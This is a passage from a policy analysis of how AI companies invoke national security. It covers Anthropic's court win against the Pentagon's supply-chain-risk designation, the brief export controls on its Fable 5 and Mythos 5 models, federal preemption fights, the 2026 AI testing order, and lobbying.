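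The remaining claim was that officials could not trust Anthropic, which government lawyers argued might secretly build its own moral views into a future model before delivering it. This is possible in principle, since a buyer cannot fully inspect how a model will behave. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do it, and Michael's memo had not explained why the Pentagon's own tests of each new model would miss such a change.

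The district court ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. It rejected a separate claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers. The best evidence of retaliation came from Michael, who had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

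Lin's reading of the social media posts is more open to dispute. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon, and she took that phrase to refer to public pressure. But both also complained about Anthropic's terms of service, which concern the contract rather than the company's public statements. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, had given the company a top secret clearance, and had never raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

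Anthropic responded that it would keep working with the government on national security "so all Americans benefit from this technology", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Americans are a smaller group than the beneficiaries in Anthropic's mission.

### After the judgment

MeriTalk reported that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from the Maven Smart System, its targeting platform. When Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit had not yet issued a final decision on the other designation, and the government's appeal of the March injunction was on hold until it did.

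Meanwhile, other parts of the government had wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration at the White House. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it was adopting an Anthropic model while the department's leaders were defending the company's designation in court.

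Officials gave the court no evidence to explain why they would work on sensitive projects with a company they considered an intolerable risk. They could have argued that using a model to find flaws in software is less dangerous than relying on one in combat. The executive branch declared a threat to national security within three days of a missed deadline. A court took six months to reject that declaration for good, and by then the Pentagon was already replacing Claude.

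### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to selected cybersecurity partners. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models before their release. The order made testing voluntary and avoided a licensing system, which David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, feared would let the biggest labs capture their regulators.

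On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence for these two models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the requirement covered any location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that the government had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences.

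The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing power. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. If he was right about the danger, the government had a good reason to act before a court or Congress could consider the matter.

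Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the danger, saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the bypass had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet make perfect safeguards, so the same standard would stop every lab from releasing new models. Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. If those tests were sound, the order denied foreigners little that they could not get elsewhere.

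Although the order applied only to foreigners, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) calls it plausible that the government had wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and used export law because it was the tool available.

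### When using a model counts as an export

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who gives controlled source code to a French colleague has exported it to France under the rule. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter, as it has done to stop chip sales to China. According to Rozenshtein, the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

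The theory is strongest for a model's weights, because giving them to a foreign employee looks like a release of technology. An ordinary user never receives the weights, but only sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it treats cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

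Commerce could reply that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to its release, and Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese labs have strengthened that argument. But the Harvard Law Review points to a precedent that complicates it. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

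Rozenshtein suggests another basis for the order. If Fable 5 told a user how to build a controlled cyberweapon, the answer itself might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. The letter did not rely on particular answers. It cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied to foreigners from every country, including ordinary users in Canada.

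The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as chips that inspectors can trace by serial number. This objection is weaker for Fable 5 than for a model people can download, because Fable 5 ran on servers under Anthropic's control and the company disabled it within hours.

Days before the June order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that independent testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic wanted this power set out in a law with clear technical standards and a fair process. The order came in a secret letter that described neither the threat nor what Anthropic would have to fix.

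Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also pointed out that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. His reaction made retaliation easier to suspect, but the evidence is much weaker than in the Pentagon case. A different department issued the order, had a specific report of a bypass, and withdrew the restrictions within three weeks.

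### How access returned

Anthropic restored access to its models through negotiation. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick let it restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. According to Tech Policy Press, the permission also covered the approved organisations' foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for deemed exports. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

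Anthropic had made concessions in return. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had added a safeguard that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. DW reported that Lutnick cited commitments by Anthropic in explaining why he lifted the restrictions.

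Some of these promises are sensible, and Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the promises were hardly voluntary, because Anthropic made them while it could not sell its best product. The settlement also left untested the legal theory that using a model is an export. The company Legion Legaltech had sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later, before any court had ruled. A judge had examined the government's evidence of a threat in the Pentagon dispute, but in June the Commerce Department itself decided when the threat began and ended.

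### Reactions abroad

For users outside the United States, the order meant that an American official could suddenly cut off a service they relied on. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had over 300,000 business customers and that its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that many executives had been "very reluctant" to acknowledge this weakness.

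European officials accepted that the models raised real security concerns but objected to shutting out allies. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*, 2026). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

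The EU then opened talks with the White House to regain access. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost access to the models. Despite its promise to benefit humanity, Anthropic could not legally serve European users until the US government agreed.

Europeans disagreed about what to do next. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for greater digital independence that would still be open. According to The Decoder, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy was struck that one foreign government could "shut down a model overnight for all non-US citizens", but he told the Science Media Center that digital sovereignty does not require self-sufficiency.

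Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, correctly predicted that access would return. He expected little immediate economic harm, because other models could do most of the same work, but worried more about cyberdefence. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that Europe was better off without models that posed such large security risks. Shamir replied that European governments and companies need the best models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The EU had obtained the earlier Mythos model about two months after the first American organisations did.

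## How the argument affects regulation

In both disputes with Anthropic, officials used existing powers. AI companies also want to influence new laws, and the national security argument has had mixed results there. The White House has adopted much of the argument's language, but Congress has not passed the national override of state laws that several companies wanted. Fear of what powerful models can do has also led the government to set up a testing scheme that some in the industry disliked.

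### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Industry witnesses were connecting light regulation with American values well before DeepSeek alarmed Washington. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then looked for recurring ideas in their testimony.

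Industry witnesses often raised three ideas, and senators repeated them. The first two were that AI will bring tremendous benefits and that nobody can stop it. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who runs the start-up DeepMedia, contrasted America's market-driven approach with China's state-driven one and warned senators against copying Chinese regulations. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthens open societies. Leach argues that this language leaves less room for criticism, because objecting to the industry starts to look like objecting to America.

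The study is better evidence of which ideas were in circulation than of how they affected regulation. Leach quotes representative passages but doesn't count how often each idea appeared, and gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the industry's share is unclear. The same hearings also produced demands for regulation. Altman told the subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models. That September, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing body. Amodei warned the senators of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years and gave this as a reason for testing and oversight.

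Opponents of regulation have also described China in contradictory ways. Gupta treated China's rules as too heavy for America to copy. In January 2025 David Sacks complained that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung" American companies when China would obviously not do the same. China has in fact had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments. Abiri cites Baidu's chatbot, which regulators held back for about six months.

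### The 2025 order and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179 on AI dominance, which led to the March submissions. It directed officials to look for rules made under the Biden order that hindered that dominance, which it said should promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The US government therefore linked a national lead in AI to benefiting humanity before OpenAI and Anthropic did so in those submissions.

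The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It was a list of recommended policies and did not change the law by itself. Trump signed three executive orders to go with it, including one to speed up permits for data centres.

| Company | Request in March 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state rules for firms that cooperate voluntarily | A voluntary federal testing scheme, but no relief from state rules |
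| Google | One national law for frontier models | Congress had passed none |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Legal protection for training on copyrighted work | The Action Plan did not recommend any |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | More power and faster permits for data centres | An executive order on permits in July 2025 |
| Anthropic | Government capacity to test powerful models | The government's testing centre survived, and the NSA gained a role |
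| Anthropic | Export limits on some model weights | The Commerce Department scrapped the existing control |
| Meta | Freedom to release open models | The Action Plan encouraged open models |

The companies did best where the White House could act alone and few voters would object. Their failure on copyright is the most telling, because OpenAI had made its strongest claim about China on that issue. Trump sympathised and said at the plan's launch that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article their models learn from. But the plan contained no recommendation on copyright, and judges continued to decide the question.

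The White House tried to use federal money to influence state AI laws. It advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds and to avoid funding states with burdensome ones. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that don't unduly restrict innovation. This policy fell well short of the national override of state laws that OpenAI and Google wanted.

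### The attempts to override state laws

The House had already passed a much stronger measure on 22 May 2025, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. Two weeks earlier, Senator Ted Cruz had held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he said America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Altman testified there in favour of "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

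The House text went further than OpenAI or Google had asked in March, because it covered far more than rules on frontier models and set no federal standard to replace the state laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, arguing that it was too blunt for such a fast-changing technology, and asked for a national transparency rule instead.

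On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators of both parties had spoken of a race with China. At Cruz's hearing, the leading Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said "we want to win against China". But many senators also wanted to protect children, musicians and their own states' right to make laws. In Buzan and his co-authors' terms, the audience accepted that there was a threat but rejected the exceptional measure proposed in response.

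Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to get a similar provision into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The order also put some states' broadband funding at risk. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so each law would stand unless a court struck it down or Congress overrode it.

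By 2026 lawmakers were asking the companies for more in return. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It would also require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

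In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before November's elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing by then concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

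At the start of December 2026, the states still set most of the binding rules written specifically for AI. California's SB 53, for example, which Anthropic endorsed before it became law, took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. Google may still get the single national law it wants, but with many more obligations than the House proposed in May 2025.

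### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

The fight over state laws depended on a claim that companies and politicians rarely stated outright, that safety rules would make America lose its lead. Abiri calls the policy built on this claim the "Regulation Sacrifice". As he describes it, the policy assumes that every month of extra speed helps national security more than removing any risk a regulator could remove, so a country should win first and make rules later. That description fits the ten-year ban on state laws fairly well, but it doesn't fit everything the companies asked for, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also wanted the government to test models.

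Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that security matters most, but thinks deregulation would deliver it only if three assumptions were all true.

Abiri argues that rivals catch up too quickly for a burst of speed to be worth much. Besides the user votes mentioned earlier, he cites results from Stanford's AI Index on two standard tests. During 2024, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. China narrowed those gaps even though America had about ten times as much computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment that year, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

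He attributes this partly to falling costs. The price of running a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell 280-fold in two years, so a follower can match an old achievement for far less than the leader spent. Researchers also change jobs and take their know-how with them, and many developers publish their models.

The gap narrowed partly because the tests have a maximum score. As the best models approach it, their scores must converge, even if the leader is still well ahead on harder problems. Epoch AI's broader index still showed an average lag of seven months. If the leader keeps advancing, it can stay seven months ahead for years while its rivals copy each of its abilities. Abiri is right that one burst of speed rarely creates a permanent gap, but a country might still keep a short lead by continuing to move quickly.

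Companies say that rules slow innovation by using up money and staff, delaying releases and driving investment abroad. Abiri replies that good rules can speed a company up, because it can plan around them. Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorisation by 40% with a "sandbox" where firms test new products under supervision. America's drug regulator took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before Congress let it charge companies fees in 1992, and about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.

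These examples support a narrower conclusion. The drug figures show that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but both are slower than no review. Firms that enter a sandbox may also have been stronger than others to begin with. Abiri's evidence from AI companies is thin. It includes IBM's report that data standards cut the time it spent clearing outside data by 58%, which is weak evidence of how a safety law would affect a frontier lab. He concedes that bad rules are expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

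His first two arguments are also in tension. If America's lead is only about seven months, a six-month delay like Baidu's could use up most of it. A rule that takes a few weeks would reduce the lead much less, and so would one that delays a product's release while the company's research continues. Many proposed rules are lighter in this way. SB 53, for example, mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, which seems unlikely to shorten a lead by months.

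Abiri disputes the claim that speed brings net security, drawing on a timetable that Amodei gave the Senate in 2023. He argues that unregulated models will soon help people carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Later they will make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually racing countries may deploy systems that nobody can control. Rivals get the same abilities within months, so the leader permanently gives up safety for a temporary advantage.

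The best argument for leading in AI is that one country's rules don't stop danger arriving from another, while a lead gives defenders time to repair their systems, as Firefox's developers did with Mythos Preview. This is a good reason to lead, but it justifies removing safety rules only if those rules would also delay the defenders. Defenders need months of early access, which companies can give them while the government tests the model.

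The case for deregulation is strongest against slow, expensive rules and weakest against requirements for testing, security and disclosure. Abiri finds a similar argument in Beijing, where leaders describe AI as a strategic technology that China must master. When China issued its final rules on generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing but kept security assessments and strict limits on content. Each government can then cite the other's leniency as a reason for its own.

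### When security adds rules

Some national security arguments lead to more oversight. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that CAISI tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers, a process that began under the Biden administration. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models to it, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

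After Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI in front of industry executives on 21 May 2026, but he cancelled the event hours before. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", Newsday reported. He signed a revised version of the order privately on 2 June.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with several steps:

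1. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
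5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

Developers can decline to take part, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order's firmest duties require the government to strengthen the defences of its own computer systems. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all and said such overreach "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

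The order gave the White House and the intelligence agencies a much larger role in evaluating frontier models before release. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), called it the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluations, which is too strong given CAISI's earlier agreements. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but declined to publish it (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

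The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the result is a licensing system voluntary "in name only". It says Trump has taken control of which models companies may release and when, without authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. Ten days after signing the June order, the administration used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so other companies had good reason to think that refusing to cooperate could keep them from releasing a model. But the order itself contains no penalty for refusing. While the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how much pressure companies face, which weakens both the critics' case and the government's.

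The June order defines a covered model only by its cyber abilities, though CAISI's agreements also cover biological and chemical weapons. The order's tests would not flag a model for discriminating against job applicants or misleading voters. When officials regulate AI as a security matter, they tend to write rules about attacks and leave most other harms to the states, whose laws the same administration is trying to override.

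### Lobbying and election money

Companies also pay lobbyists to make their arguments in Washington. In 2025, the last full year of disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying, up from less than $300,000 each in 2023. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though it also lobbies on children's safety, privacy, competition and many other issues. These figures exclude state lobbying and most of what companies spend on research and public campaigns.

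Election spending is much larger. A super PAC is an American political committee that can accept unlimited donations to influence elections if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 and raised about $125 million by the end of the year. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who want a single national framework and light regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's frontier AI safety bill. The group said state laws like his would help China win the AI race.

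In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards and export controls on chips. Meta, on the other side, set up its own super PACs to back state candidates friendly to the industry, and by that month it planned to spend $65 million.

Both camps say they want America to lead, so voters could hear the national security argument for and against the same law. The donations on each side reflect the donors' views on regulation more closely than they reflect this shared goal. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI's policy is. The November result also doesn't show that either camp's spending worked. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, and many other things could explain why Democrats won both chambers.

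### What a sequence of events can prove

If a company asks for a policy and the government adopts it, the company may have persuaded officials, or officials may have wanted it already. Executive Order 14179 came about seven weeks before the March 2025 submissions, so they cannot have caused its language about dominance. The Action Plan came four months after the submissions, so they could have influenced it. But the companies had asked for conflicting things, so whatever the White House decided was bound to please some of them.

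Better evidence would be a text that changed after someone objected, with a record of why. The June 2026 executive order comes closest. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that Trump rejected the May draft after Sacks raised concerns. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, while some in the industry had pushed for 14, and the signed order allows 30. The University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a reposted news report, says Trump approved the order once he felt that enough of the industry accepted the 30-day window.

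This is good evidence that industry opinion affected the length of the window. It is weaker evidence that the China argument did, because executives could have wanted a shorter delay for commercial reasons and Trump could have cited China to explain a decision he made on other grounds. A survey experiment can isolate the argument's effect on the public. Researchers would describe the same AI rule to two randomly chosen groups, mention China to only one, and compare support for the rule. But the June order depended on a handful of officials and executives.

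The industry's influence also had limits. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance, found the two versions of the order substantially the same, and wrote that Sacks may have "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war". The government still decides which models count as covered, and companies still fear that a voluntary scheme will become mandatory.

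## What best explains the companies' positions

AI companies might argue from national security because they believe the argument, because it makes them money, because it suits whoever is listening, or because they depend on the government. These explanations can overlap. An executive who fears Chinese AI may also profit from rules against it, and people readily come to believe what is good for their business. Evidence can therefore rarely rule an explanation out, but each one makes different predictions:

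- If companies sincerely believe the argument, they should make it to every audience, have made it before the government did, accept losses for it, and change their policies when the evidence about the danger changes.
- If commercial interest drives them, they should choose security measures that help their own products or hurt their rivals, and keep asking for the same things when their stated reasons change.
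- If they adapt to their audience, they should stress American power in Washington and humanity at international summits, and pick up each new administration's vocabulary.
- If they depend on the state, they should avoid contradicting the officials who control contracts, permits and export licences, and give way when those officials threaten them.

The disputes over chips and open models support part of the commercial explanation. Nvidia, Anthropic and Meta all want America to lead, so that shared belief can't explain why they ask for different policies, each suited to the company's own business. It could still explain why they care which country leads.

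### The same company before different audiences

Anthropic is the easiest company to compare across audiences because it addressed an international summit, the White House and the Senate between February and December 2025. In a statement after the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, Anthropic shared the goal of "responsibly advancing AI for the benefit of humanity" and said it wanted to "ensure democratic societies lead in AI", without mentioning China. A month later it told the White House that it hoped America "remains dominant over China and our other adversaries". In December Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told senators that AI companies should put American security first.

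Anthropic wanted democratic societies to lead in AI, but when it addressed Americans it named only America. Its proposals changed much less. In Paris too, it wanted governments to pay more attention to the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, and it warned about biological weapons and authoritarian military power. It called the summit a "missed opportunity", which suggests that it was not trying to please the hosts.

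Chhabra did tell the Republican-led Senate that the Biden administration's action had not been "decisive or rapid enough" to extend America's lead. But he used this to warn the Trump administration against repeating the mistake, in the same month that it approved H200 sales to China.

In March 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House that state laws helped China. A few months later, it became the first American company to sign the European Union's code of practice, which helps developers comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Commercial interest explains both decisions, since OpenAI had to obey the Act anyway if it wanted to sell in Europe, and the code offered a convenient way to do it. A belief that safety rules could make America lose its lead explains only the complaint, because European rules should then worry OpenAI too.

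By 2026 OpenAI's wording differed less between audiences. Its June policy agenda, written largely for American policymakers, mentioned neither China nor a race. Later that month, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met world leaders at a G7 summit in France, where Altman reportedly proposed an international forum on AI. Altman then wrote that "Everyone on Earth should benefit from this technology", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI's language in Washington had changed more since 2025 than it now differed from its language elsewhere.

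### Before and after the January 2025 order

A company that praised American dominance in March 2025 may only have been repeating Trump's order of 23 January back to the White House.

Anthropic had made the underlying argument earlier. On 6 January, Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) in The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that America must lead the world in AI "to preserve national security", called for strong export controls and expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. Anthropic's March submission repeated the request for controls and made a similar forecast, so the company did not take either from the order. But Amodei and Pottinger had already tailored their article to Trump, offering his incoming administration the chance of "a historic advantage".

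The word "dominant" is the most likely echo. In Paris in February, Anthropic had used "dominance" to describe what authoritarian countries might achieve with military AI. In its March submission, it wanted dominance for America. It was still using the word in May 2026, when it wrote that companies in democratic nations had built "the tools for AI dominance".

OpenAI also argued that democracies should lead in AI before Trump's order, but it did so on the same day as Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. The company may have believed the argument or been adapting to the Biden administration, and the timing fits both explanations about equally well. Meta had made its security case for open models by March 2024, so it didn't get the argument from Trump either.

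Google is more likely to have echoed the government, because its post calling for democracies to lead in AI appeared less than two weeks after the order. But the post resembled OpenAI's earlier statement more than it resembled the order, which was about American dominance.

All these comparisons are harder because DeepSeek released R1 in the same week as the order, so tougher language in March could have been a response to either event. Amodei wrote at the time that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that Anthropic had been watching DeepSeek for over a year. Previously, he said, three to five companies, all American, had been able to build models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could as well. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, but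 Amodei had wanted the same controls before the evidence arrived, and DeepSeek was also a new competitor.

### Positions that cost money or favour

The best evidence that a company believes what it says is its willingness to accept a loss it can't expect to recover. Anthropic has refused Chinese-owned customers, which supports the view that it sincerely fears Chinese AI. It also refused the Pentagon's terms, risking billions of dollars in revenue by defying officials. That refusal is mainly evidence against the view that dependence on the state explains its positions.

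In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also explains how a company can recover some of that loss. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He says those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

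Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and tells the story to show that good conduct spreads. But if responsible practices attract staff and customers, Anthropic recovers part of what it gives up by adopting them. Its sacrifices may still be sincere, but they are weaker evidence of sincerity than they would be if they brought no reward.

OpenAI's clearest recent sacrifice is a delayed stock market listing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But a delay only postpones the money a listing would raise, and an outsider can't tell whether safety was the main reason. Anthropic raised a record sum when it listed its shares two months after asking the industry to slow down, so supporting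 a slowdown evidently didn't deter investors.

In 2026, the government made it riskier for AI companies to defy it. By early June, Trump had issued a national security memorandum that requires agencies to make sure no company can disable or alter an AI system the military relies on unless the government approves. Agencies must also end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Mowshowitz, in *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum*, interprets this as an attempt to exclude Anthropic permanently by legal means.

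After that, in September, OpenAI and Google both publicly supported slower AI development, while Trump wanted to keep going. If dependence on the state mainly determined what companies say, the two companies should have stayed close to the White House's position.

One reason the companies could risk disagreeing with the state is that it also depends on them. Mowshowitz quotes reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA in June, helping it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes extensive cooperation despite the public tension. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, called American AI companies "central collaborators" in national security.

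### The turn to pacing

Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. It is a hard test of the companies' motives because it seems to contradict what they had told Washington about speed.

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic still told America and its allies to "avoid squandering our advantage". In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would check each model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for the ability to automate AI research. He thought stronger measures might become necessary, but wrote "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". He also compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

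OpenAI published its own plan, *Built for broad benefit*, on 8 June. In it, Altman and Pachocki (2026) proposed an international organisation that could help the world take joint action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They wrote that commercial and national competition create incentives that are "hard to escape". They wanted many countries and companies to be able to build AI and hold power. Unlike Anthropic, they did not ask for an American or democratic lead.

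The same plan lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argued that making AI safe is a hard research problem that people will need AI to solve. Mowshowitz welcomed the support for a possible slowdown but thought the plan never resolved the contradiction between that support and OpenAI's open pursuit of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its more capable successors.

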